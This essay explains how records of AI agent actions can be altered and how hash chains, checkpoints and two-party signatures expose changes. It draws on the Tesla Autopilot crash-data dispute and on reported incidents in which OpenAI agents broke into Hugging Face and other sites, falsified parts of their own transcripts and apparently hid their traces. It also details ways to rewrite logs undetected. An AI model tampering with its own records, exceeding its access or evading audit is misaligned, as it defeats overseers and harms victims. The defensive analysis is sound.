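# Tampering with AI agent records after an incident, and ledgers signed by both parties

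## Agent records, how they can be changed, and how a change is detected

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools with some independence from human direction. Agents built on large language models now delete files, send messages and issue payments (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Auditable Agents*). When one of those actions causes harm, investigators consult a log, which is a file or database where software records each step. The organization that runs the agent, its operator, usually keeps the log on its own machines. The operator may also have to pay for the harm, and an ordinary digital file does not prevent the operator from changing entries before investigators read them. Since the early 1990s, cryptographers have published methods for detecting such changes, and ledgers signed by both parties to a transaction build on those methods.

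Suppose firm A needs 100 units of a component, but its purchasing agent orders 1,000 at €40 each from firm B's sales agent, for a total of €40,000. Someone at A then changes 1,000 to 100 in the purchasing agent's log. If the changed entry is accepted, A owes only €4,000. B's log still shows 1,000, but B could have edited its own log just as easily. An arbitrator who receives both logs cannot tell from the logs alone which one was altered.

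### Who writes the record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) defines an agent action as any discrete step in a run: a tool call, a decision at an approval gate, a request that hands work to another agent, or an outside effect such as a file write. More than one party can record such a step.

The harness, the software that runs an agent and passes on its tool calls, usually also keeps the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of records in every one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the running software. The other three kept an append-only log, which that same software wrote. A language model did the reading for the audit, citing a file and line for each verdict, and a model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.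 No human annotator rechecked this property, so the exact count is a little uncertain.

The operator often has other systems that record part of what the agent does. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent sends emails. Besides the agent's own log, there is one from the authorization server, which issues permissions, and one from the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through. The paper treats the server and the gateway as independent writers because other teams run them. That seems fair for an audit inside the firm, but this independence would help less in A's dispute with B, where one side would hold all three logs.

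B is A's counterparty, the other side of the interaction. A counterparty can be a service that the agent calls, such as a bank's payment system, or another organization's agent. Either can keep a log on machines that the first agent's operator does not control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sorts agent records by whether the agent is interacting with another agent (messages, delegated tasks), a human (approval requests and decisions) or a system (tool calls, file changes). The order for 1,000 units passes between two agents, so each agent's harness can record it for its own owner.

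### Six faults

The change from 1,000 to 100 edited an existing entry. Someone at A could also have deleted the order entry, so that B's delivery notice came directly after B's quotation. An inserted entry records something that did not happen, or did not happen at that time, such as a cancellation that an employee writes in June and back-dates to the afternoon of the order in March. Reordering changes the sequence of entries but not their text. For example, it can make a manager's approval appear before the agent's purchase when the manager actually approved it afterward.

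Cutting off the end of a log means deleting its latest entries in one block, which leaves the earlier entries unchanged. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* calls this truncation and says that an intruder naturally wants to remove the most recent entries, which the system wrote just before the break-in.

Omission differs from all of these because the event is never recorded, so nobody has to alter the log afterwards. A backup or a hash may still reveal a deleted entry, but an omitted event leaves no trace in that log.

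Outside attackers may tamper with records, as well as the operator's staff. Ma and Tsudik note that an experienced attacker often targets the logging system first. More recently, agents themselves have been suspected of tampering. Brömme cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence.

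A fault in a record also does not prove that anyone intended it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified software, and in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. In the teaching case by Zhao and colleagues, one hour of the authorization server's log is lost by accident during a storage migration. They argue that the auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure and leave open whether the agent broke a rule, because a permission missing from the surviving records may still have existed.

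Routine deletion is a third case, because organizations have ordinary reasons, such as privacy, to discard old data. A log can allow for this. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that clears the encrypted contents of rows past their retention period but never removes the rows, and adds an entry that records the clearing. An auditor can then distinguish a recorded deletion from an unexplained gap, but can't tell from the gap alone whether it was deliberate, because a disk fault can leave the same gap as a worried employee deleting records.

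Careful reading does not reliably detect these changes. Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or added one passage in each of 115 agent records, and kept only alterations subtle enough to get past a strong model that saw both versions side by side. They then gave altered and original copies separately to language models and to people. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human annotators, by majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. These figures are for careful forgeries. Clumsy ones would be easier to catch, but changing 1,000 to 100 in a single field is not clumsy.

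### Hashes, canonical form and signatures

The physical form of paper records gives them some protection against tampering. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) give the example of a laboratory notebook, whose sewn-in, numbered pages, with no blanks between entries, make it hard to alter anything without leaving signs. Digital files lack this physical protection, so Haber and Stornetta concluded that any protection would have to apply to the data itself and not depend on the medium.

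The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The function is quick to compute, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. SHA-256, which several of the systems here use, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If someone changes 1,000 to 100 in an order, the new hash does not visibly resemble the old one. A hash also lets an organization commit to a document without showing it to anyone, because nobody can feasibly work out the document from its hash alone unless the document is easy to guess.

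A matching hash is evidence that a record's bytes are the same as before. As Brömme points out, it does not establish who wrote the record, who authorized it or whether it is true. If an agent mistakenly orders 1,000 units, the record of that order will still match its hash as long as no one alters it.

Two records with the same meaning can also have different hashes, because a hash depends on the exact bytes. A's harness might store the order as `{"quantity":1000,"price":40}` and B's as `{"price":40.0,"quantity":1000}`. These are the same order, but their hashes differ, so two honest firms would seem to contradict each other. The parties therefore first agree on a canonical form, one fixed way to write the data before hashing. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026), a system that records whether a coding agent had permission for each action, sorts the field names before hashing. Bindschaedler and colleagues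 use a binary format with strict rules, because JSON, the text format in the example above, allows variation in decimal numbers, field order and accented characters.

A canonical form can also erase differences that matter. Zhou found that the part of CATP that connects it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, joined the pieces of a command with spaces before hashing. An instruction to delete one file named "a b" and an instruction to delete two files, "a" and "b", would become the same text and so have the same hash.

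A signer computes a digital signature from a message using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The checker has to get the public key from a source it trusts because, as Zhou notes, a key supplied only in the record cannot establish who had the right to sign.

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. They rank signed records highest because a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. That ranking makes sense against an outsider who lacks the key, but it overrates signatures in the purchase, because A holds its own key. A can change the quantity from 1,000 to 100 and sign the new entry, and the new signature will be as valid as the original was.

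### The hash chain

Hashing each entry separately would protect very little, because someone who edits an entry can replace its hash in the same minute. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is entry number $i$ in canonical form, $H$ is the hash function, the two bars mean joining two strings end to end, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each hash is computed from the previous one, so the latest hash, called the log head, depends on every entry so far. Designs differ in what else they hash. For example, *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) adds the time, the author's identity and the author's signature to the input of each hash.

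Suppose A's harness kept such a chain and someone changed only the middle entry. The four-character hashes below are made up for this example.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B quotes €40 per unit | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | A orders 1,000 units at €40 (someone has changed this to 100) | b40d | 19f6 |
| 3 | B confirms the order | e852 | 5a07 |

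A verifier recomputes the hashes from the top, using each result to compute the next. The recomputed hash matches the stored one for entry 1 but not for entries 2 and 3. Nobody changed the text of entry 3, but its hash depends on the hash of entry 2, so the verifier knows that the log went wrong at entry 2. The arbitrator can't recover the old quantity from the stored hash but can use it to check a guess. If changing the quantity back to 1,000 and leaving everything else alone produces b40d, the restored entry is the one the harness hashed. Finding out who changed it, and why, still requires ordinary investigation.

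The verifier in *aiAuthZ* recomputes the chain from its start and reports the first problem as a gap in the numbering, a wrong reference to the preceding row, or a row whose contents do not match its own hash. Only the last would occur here.

### The log head, and who has a copy

An employee at A could also replace b40d with 19f6 and e852 with 5a07. Every line of the table would then be internally consistent, and the altered log would pass. A longer log needs more replacements, but a computer can make them.

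Engineers call such a log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof because it can reveal a later change but cannot prevent one. Detecting the change also depends on a checkpoint, which is a copy of a log head held by someone who does not control the log. *Traceable World State* (2026), which presents a log for robots, acknowledges that an attacker who can replace the full log and every outside checkpoint can compute a new chain with no internal contradiction. If B had noted e852 on the day of the order, B could show that it differs from 5a07, the head of A's rewritten log.

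The checkpoint also helps detect the removal of entries from the end of the log. The chain alone cannot reveal this, even when the culprit recomputes nothing. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening layer for AI agents that design genomes, explains that every initial stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the table is cut after entry 1, for example, a valid one-entry log remains. A verifier therefore needs the head, and preferably the number of entries, from a source other than the log's keeper. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, requires the keeper to be able to prove that individual events are still present and that the current log is consistent with its past versions.

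A checkpoint covers only the entries that existed when it was taken. Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries with an outside checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint exposed a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550, because all 400 entries it covered were still in place. Likewise, if B copied the head after the quotation but before the order, that copy would not help detect tampering with the order.

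The table below shows what a verifier can find for each of the six faults. The middle column applies if the culprit left the stored hashes unchanged. The right-hand column applies if the verifier has a trusted copy of the head from after the disputed events.

| Fault | Chain alone | Chain and trusted log head |
|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | Mismatch at that entry | Mismatch, even if the culprit recomputed the later hashes |
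| Deleted entry | Mismatch at the next entry | The same |
| Inserted entry | Mismatch where it went in | The same |
| Reordering | Mismatch at the first entry out of place | The same |
| Cut-off end | Nothing | The log's head differs from the trusted copy |
| Omission | Nothing | Nothing |

Verifying the chain does not always expose back-dating. If the June employee adds the false cancellation at the end of the log and types a March date, the chain still verifies, because it fixes the order in which entries arrived, not whether they are true. The entry's position after those from April and May reveals the false date. Nothing comparable exposes the tampering in the last row, because a chain protects only what somebody put into it. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and made the harness leave out or invent passages as it wrote, and the chain verified in all 28 runs.

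### From linked time stamps to two signatures

Haber and Stornetta introduced this way of chaining records. They imagined a service that stamps documents with the date, and wanted to stop the service itself from helping a client lie. In their scheme, clients send in the hash of a document. The certificate for request number $n$ contains that number, the time, the client's identity, the hash, and linking information from the previous certificate. This linking information includes a hash of the link before it. Once the next request arrives, the service tells the client the next requester's identity.

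Anyone who doubts a time stamp can ask that next client for the next certificate, which should contain the disputed hash, and can continue along the chain until satisfied. The service cannot backdate a document, because other clients already hold the certificates issued after that date. It cannot postdate one either, because the certificate would have to include parts of requests that nobody has made yet. Haber and Stornetta concede that the service could still cheat by making a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

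Publishing the checkpoint in print makes that much harder. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, reports that a company called Surety has used the method since 1995, and shows Haber in 2018 with the chain's current hash in the *New York Times*. Every copy of that issue contains the checkpoint, so a forger would have to replace them all.

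The 1991 paper also contains a less famous scheme that is closer to the situation of A and B and can work without a central service. The document's hash determines, by a fixed pseudorandom rule, a list of $k$ other clients, and each of them signs the hash together with the time. The forger therefore cannot choose the signers directly. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of clients would cheat, a forger must try about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ hashes before the rule picks only cheats. With half of all clients corrupt and $k = 40$, that is about a trillion attempts.

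A purchase already involves a second party of this kind, with opposing interests. In bilateral signing, each party to an interaction signs the record with its own key, and the two keys are under separate control. If both firms had signed the order for 1,000 units, A could not produce a version for 100 with B's signature unless B agreed to sign it. B could also show the arbitrator A's signature on the original, even if A's own log had since changed.

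## Two incidents in which one side held the record

Firms A and B each kept a log of the order, so the arbitrator at least had two versions to compare. People harmed by an automated system often have no log of their own and must ask the company they are suing or investigating for one. This happened in a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 car crash in Florida, and again after OpenAI's agents entered other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026.

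### The crash snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour while he bent to look for a dropped phone, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee said he had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, claiming that Autopilot was defective. Like an agent built on a language model, Autopilot acts in the world while its maker keeps most of the records.

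The plaintiffs wanted a file that Tesla calls a snapshot, which holds data from the car's systems around the time of a crash. Tesla can turn it into a video of what the car detected and what it was about to do. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes how Tesla normally receives and stores the file. The car's computer compresses the data into one file and sends it to Tesla over the air. Tesla's system unpacks the file, spreads its contents across several servers and indexes them under two identifiers, one for that car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. A search for either identifier should find the snapshot.

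Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, used court records to trace the file that night. The car uploaded it automatically right after the crash, at 9:14 p.m., and Tesla's headquarters soon sent an automated message confirming receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was routine. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard* describes the same sequence for Tesla snapshots in general. A specialist may still be able to recover a file marked for deletion, because its bytes usually stay on the chip until new data overwrites them. Without that recovery, Tesla had the only usable copy.

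About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two parts from the wreck to a Tesla service center: the media control unit, which ran the center screen, and the Autopilot control unit, which contained the snapshot. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the meeting. A technician copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive and, Riso testified, told him it was corrupted before handing the drive back. The technician said he had never powered on the Autopilot unit. Tesla later withdrew the technician's testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the inspection. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, told the court that powering on the unit can start a software update, which could overwrite the deleted file.

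The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data and video in May 2023. According to the district court, Tesla said it found forward-camera footage and some diagnostic logs, but that neither identifier led to a snapshot. Tesla concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla repeated that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

That August, the plaintiffs obtained both units from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash investigation. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot unit to find out what it held. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected that this was exactly what he would suggest if he wanted to destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to extract the data himself. In October 2024 he opened a forensic copy of the unit's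 contents and within minutes found the data the car had marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then conceded that the data had been on its servers all along.

### Deleted, mislaid or withheld

Both sides now agree that Tesla had the snapshot, but they disagree about why Tesla failed to produce it. The plaintiffs told the district court that Tesla had indexed the file correctly and that someone at the company later went into the servers and tried to delete it. They also said Tesla had talked the police investigator out of requesting the snapshot, and had tried to delete or overwrite the car's copy once the plaintiffs had access to it. They asked for a default judgment, which would have decided the case in their favor without a trial, or at least a ruling that Autopilot was defective.

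Tesla answered that it had searched diligently where it normally keeps snapshots. It called missing this one a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight, and said the plaintiffs had lost nothing because they now had all the data well before trial.

On April 14, 2025, Judge Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She called its conduct a "negligent failure" and ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent obtaining and testing the snapshot. She also noted that the burden of proving bad faith for a default judgment is exceptionally high. The plaintiffs did not meet it, and the ruling does not settle how the file went missing.

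Some of the testimony makes it harder to believe that Tesla simply searched for the data and failed to find it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. It is unclear how this fits with Tesla having had the data all along. The deletion may have removed the index entries but left the underlying files on other servers, which would also explain why a search by identifier found nothing. This is a guess that only Tesla's server logs could confirm.

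The two sides also disagreed about what the recovered data showed. In the video shown to the jury, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said this proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Brett Schreiber, who represented the plaintiffs, said it showed that the car had failed to warn its driver that the road was ending. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million.

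Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence of defects in the car (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal is pending.

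### What a signed receipt from Tesla would have settled

Tesla's confirmation message was close to a receipt, meaning a signed statement of an action that one party saw or carried out. If Tesla's server had signed the message, included the time and the snapshot's hash, and sent a copy to the car's owner or insurer, the plaintiffs could have produced it in May 2023, and Tesla could not have maintained that the car never sent the file. The receipt would have settled on the first day whether Tesla had the data, which the two sides instead argued over for about seventeen months. The hash would also have let the court check that the file recovered from the chip matched the one Tesla received in 2019.

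Where the receipt is kept matters as much as the signature. The real confirmation stayed on a chip in police custody for more than five years, and it took a specialist to extract it. A signature from the car would not help much, because bilateral signing requires the two keys to be under separate control, and Tesla, which writes the car's software, would probably control both.

A receipt also doesn't preserve the data it describes. If a software update had overwritten the chip and Tesla's servers had really lost their copy, the hash would have proved that a snapshot once existed, but nobody could have turned it back into a video. A receipt from April 2019 would not have shown who later deleted what, or why. To find that out, the plaintiffs would have needed a trustworthy log of access to Tesla's servers, and only Tesla would have been keeping one.

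### Hugging Face, with logs at both ends

In the second case the victims had some records of their own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that the company had detected an intrusion into part of its infrastructure. It attributed the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the breach to "an AI agent framework". According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI linked the incident that same day to its own agents, which it had been evaluating at the time.

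Hugging Face later published a timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The company recovered them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and matched them to its own platform's logs. Agreement between logs kept in different places is good evidence that an action took place. But the timeline includes only the actions the company could recover, so the true total may be higher.

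Hugging Face's logs could show what reached its systems, but not what OpenAI had asked the agents to do, how the agents coordinated, or why they joined in. OpenAI had those records and invited two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine them on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied mainly on two sources from OpenAI. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on a message board. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and written reasoning of one agent run.

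The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. After the second visit they reported that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a broader set of transcripts on the third. Even then, a small fraction of the agents' communication was missing, and the reconstructed times of events could be slightly off. Many agents stopped early on July 12, and the investigators did not know why. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

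OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. They write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They praise the company for being forthcoming. They took no payment but accepted free computing credits for their experiments. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other AI companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. None of this suggests that OpenAI altered the transcripts, but the investigators had few independent ways to check because the company had supplied the evidence.

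Wijk and colleagues found that the agents themselves had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. A hash chain would not detect this if the transcripts were already false when the harness wrote them.

If a transcript shows one request and Hugging Face's platform logged a different one, an investigator knows that at least one of the records is wrong. This check works only for actions that reached Hugging Face. If an agent falsifies the record of a command it ran inside its own sandbox, there may be no other party with a record to compare.

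Signed requests might also have identified the operator sooner. If the intruding agents had been using a key that belonged to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have named the company on July 16 instead of four days later. But intruders, unlike the parties to a purchase, have no reason to sign in their own name. These agents had also passed through other parties' systems on the way, so a signature on the last request could have pointed to one of those parties or to the owner of a stolen credential.

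Wijk and colleagues would have gained more from a checkpoint. If OpenAI had been sending the log heads of its transcripts to an outside party during the evaluation, the investigators could have confirmed that nobody had changed those transcripts since. With a count of runs as well, they could have checked whether any transcripts were missing. They would still have needed other evidence to find the passages that the agents had falsified when first writing them.

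### An Australian portal, twelve weeks later

On June 18, 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Services Australia, the agency responsible for government payments and services, received no notice until September 10, 84 days after the access.

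*OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known of the access since mid-August. OpenAI then sent its notice to a publicly listed email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the notice took five more days to reach the country's cybersecurity department, according to a *Financial Times* story relayed by Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*. The public learned of the access when Albanese told reporters. By September 24, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) had reported it alongside a finding by Transluce, an AI research group, that agents had probed data providers for flaws during routine tasks.

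Zainab Ali Majid, a co-founder of the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security, told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI has the main access to its agents' reasoning logs, while the victims hold some records. Services Australia might find the agent's requests in a server log without learning what task led to them. OpenAI could look up the task but would need Australia's help to determine which of the files were confidential.

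A record signed by both sides could have combined these halves. OpenAI would have signed the agent's request with its key, and the portal would have signed its reply together with the hash of each file it sent. From June 18 onward, Services Australia would have had proof of whose agent had called, and OpenAI would have had a list of exactly what the agent received. This assumes that the agent went through the part of the portal that signs replies, which an unauthorized route may well avoid.

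OpenAI knew about the access for more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia, so better records, even signed by both parties, could not have removed that part of the delay. Both parties could hold a perfect record for months without anyone reading it or contacting the other party.

### Fifty-five websites and the word "deleted"

On October 1, Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites between March and September 20. The websites belonged to companies, nonprofits and government agencies, including the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. The firm also reported that the agents had erased records of what they did or made them inaccessible. The Straits Times called this a cover-up in its headline, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), but according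 to a caption in the same article, Asymmetric could not determine whether it was deliberate.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the agents deleted access logs or put them out of reach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) is more detailed and describes two gaps. The agents sent data through a notification service whose messages expire after 12 hours by default, so investigators have some evidence that data left the websites but don't know what the data was. From June 14, the agents also created private accounts on a service that scans websites, after which outsiders could no longer see much of what they did there.

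Neither gap required an agent to delete anything. The messages would have expired automatically, no matter who sent them. The activity in the private accounts may still exist in the scanning service's records, where the company could retrieve it. The second gap is therefore less serious than the first, although both looked the same to investigators working from public information.

Pippa Thompson, another of Asymmetric's founders, said the agents may have been using these tools deliberately to cover their tracks. The firm could not establish whether this was intentional or a side effect of the restrictions on the agents during a test. The report's phrase "deliberate subterfuge", quoted by the Indian Express, goes further than that evidence allows. An agent that needs to pass data along might choose a notification service because it works, without considering how long the messages last.

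The findings are preliminary in other ways. Asymmetric investigated for 48 hours using only public data, and Smalley notes that no outside expert has confirmed the results. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks" such as reading public web pages. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, whose website was among the 55, said the agents had not accessed private information. Asymmetric says it cannot rule out that they obtained sensitive data elsewhere. These claims are compatible, and the expired messages are part of the reason nobody outside OpenAI can test them properly.

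### Logs that expire on schedule

Evidence disappears this way after many incidents in which nobody is trying to hide anything. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes this problem in incidents involving shadow AI, which means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Organizations keep logs for a limited period before new entries replace the oldest, so the time for collecting evidence starts running out as soon as the incident occurs.

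In Wityak's experience, the first records lost are usually firewall logs of outgoing connections to AI services. These logs are often the clearest evidence of what data left the organization and when, but they have frequently expired before her team arrives. She describes clients who promised her team logs, then said three days later that they could not find them or had never stored them. If the only evidence is in the memory of an employee's computer, anything the employee does on it may overwrite that evidence. greentheonly objected to powering on the Autopilot unit for the same reason.

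Wityak gives no figures, and companies that call in LevelBlue may have worse records than most. But the dates of the Australian incident show how easily a delay can outlast a server's logs. For example, a server that keeps access logs for 30 days would discard the entries for June 18 on July 18, about a month before OpenAI learned of the access. With a 90-day limit, the entries would last until September 16, one day after the notice reached the cybersecurity department. A legal duty to preserve evidence can require an organization to suspend its usual deletion, but the organization can't do this for an incident it doesn't know about.

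A receipt can be kept after the data it describes is deleted, because it is small and need not contain the data. Suppose the notification service had deleted each message after 12 hours but kept a signed receipt with the time, the account and the message's hash. Investigators could then download the public tables that the agents had been looking for, such as health statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and hash them. A match would show that the message contained public data, which would support OpenAI's account. If nothing matched, the message might have contained a confidential file, or a public table that the agent had reformatted before sending it.

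The receipt would also identify only the account. An agent can open an account with a disposable email address and create a new key for it, so investigators could connect the account to OpenAI only through OpenAI's own records or a key already tied to the company.

A receipt from the notification service could not show why the agent chose that service. According to The Indian Express, Asymmetric's researchers want the agents' reasoning logs to find out why, and have also called for an analysis of the model transcripts, the tool calls, the targeted websites' internal logs and the records of the outside services the agents used. OpenAI holds the reasoning logs, transcripts and tool calls. The other records are spread across dozens of organizations, each of which deletes its logs on its own schedule.

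## A hash-chained log kept by the operator alone

Tesla and OpenAI each held records that outsiders could not check for later changes. An operator can hash-chain its own log without anyone's help, but it can also recompute the chain after changing an entry.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes in detail how such a log works. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI Ltd posted the first version on March 29, 2026, and a second on August 19. The second expires on February 19, 2027.

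This Internet-Draft is not a standard, and individuals can post such drafts without the IETF's approval. Its header gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but the IETF's listing of Sharif's first version shows an individual draft with no intended status and no publication stream. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an IETF session on auditing agents, which the IETF declined on July 6. Sharif's format does have some users, since he thanks several unnamed developers who built production software on the first version and reported what it lacked.

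### A record of the order

Every record has twelve mandatory fields. If A's purchasing agent used this format, the record of its order to B would look roughly like this.

| Field | Content for A's order |
|---|---|
| `record_id` | A random identifier for this record |
| `timestamp` | The time of the order |
| `agent_id` and `agent_version` | The purchasing agent, and the release of its software |
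| `session_id` | The run during which the agent placed the order |
| `action_type` | `tool_call` |
| `action_detail` | The name of the ordering tool, and a hash of the order's parameters |
| `outcome` | `success` |
| `trust_level` | A grade from L0, for an agent with no cryptographic identity, to L4 |
| `record_phase` | Whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action |
| `parent_record_id` | The identifier of the preceding record |
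| `prev_hash` | The hash of the preceding record |

The quantity, 1,000, does not appear in the record because Sharif, for privacy, forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and allows only their hashes. A would keep the order in another system, linked by the record's identifier. Anyone changing 1,000 to 100 would therefore have to change both the stored order and the hash.

A hash does not reliably hide data as easy to guess as an order. At the speeds Sharif reports, a competitor who obtained the log and knew everything except the quantity could try every number from 1 to 10,000 in about a second. Sharif writes of a similar field that nobody can reverse the hash to recover the data, which is too strong a claim for an order.

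Sharif added `record_phase` in August because a record written after an action cannot prove that anyone checked the action against a policy beforehand. Systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act must now write a record before any action that moves money. But the recording software sets `record_phase` itself, and a reader normally cannot tell whether the value is correct.

The draft's sample session has an example of this problem. One record's phase field marks it as written before a tool call, but the record includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which couldn't be known until the call finished. This is probably an editing slip, since the same record appears without the phase field in Sharif's first version. None of the draft's verification steps would detect the contradiction.

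### Canonical form, hashes and signatures

The software first converts each record to canonical form with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in only one way. The two firms' differently written versions of the order would both become `{"price":40,"quantity":1000}` and so have the same hash.

The software then hashes the result with SHA-256 and stores the hash in the next record:

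$$\text{prev\_hash}_N = \text{hex}\big(\text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(\text{record}_{N-1}))\big)$$

Here "hex" means hexadecimal notation. Record $N-1$ contains its own `prev_hash`, so each hash depends on all earlier records in the session. The first record's `prev_hash` is empty.

Signatures are optional for every record. To add one, the software takes the record without its signature field, puts it in canonical form, hashes it and signs the hash with the agent's private key. The next record's `prev_hash` covers the signature as well.

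The verification procedure checks only the signatures present in the log. An intruder without the key could therefore delete every signature, change an entry, recompute the hashes and still pass verification. A verifier who knew the original log had signatures would notice they were missing, but the procedure does not include checking whether it had any.

A session should end with a closing record that contains a session hash:

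$$\text{session\_hash} = \text{hex}\big(\text{SHA-256}(\text{prev\_hash}_1 \parallel \dots \parallel \text{prev\_hash}_N)\big)$$

Record $N$ is the closing record. The session hash depends on every record before it, so an outsider who has a copy of the hash can use it as a log head.

Each session starts a new chain, and an agent that splits into parallel paths must use a separate session for each path. Separate logs also avoid the silent loss of records that can occur when several programs append to one ledger at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured losses of 9.66% of the records with two writers and 31.32% with eight.

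However, the chains do not protect one another. If A deletes the whole session that contains the order, no hash in any other session changes. If that session had branched off from another, the parent session would still contain a reference to it, but otherwise the remaining logs might contain no trace of it.

### Rewriting the log with the key

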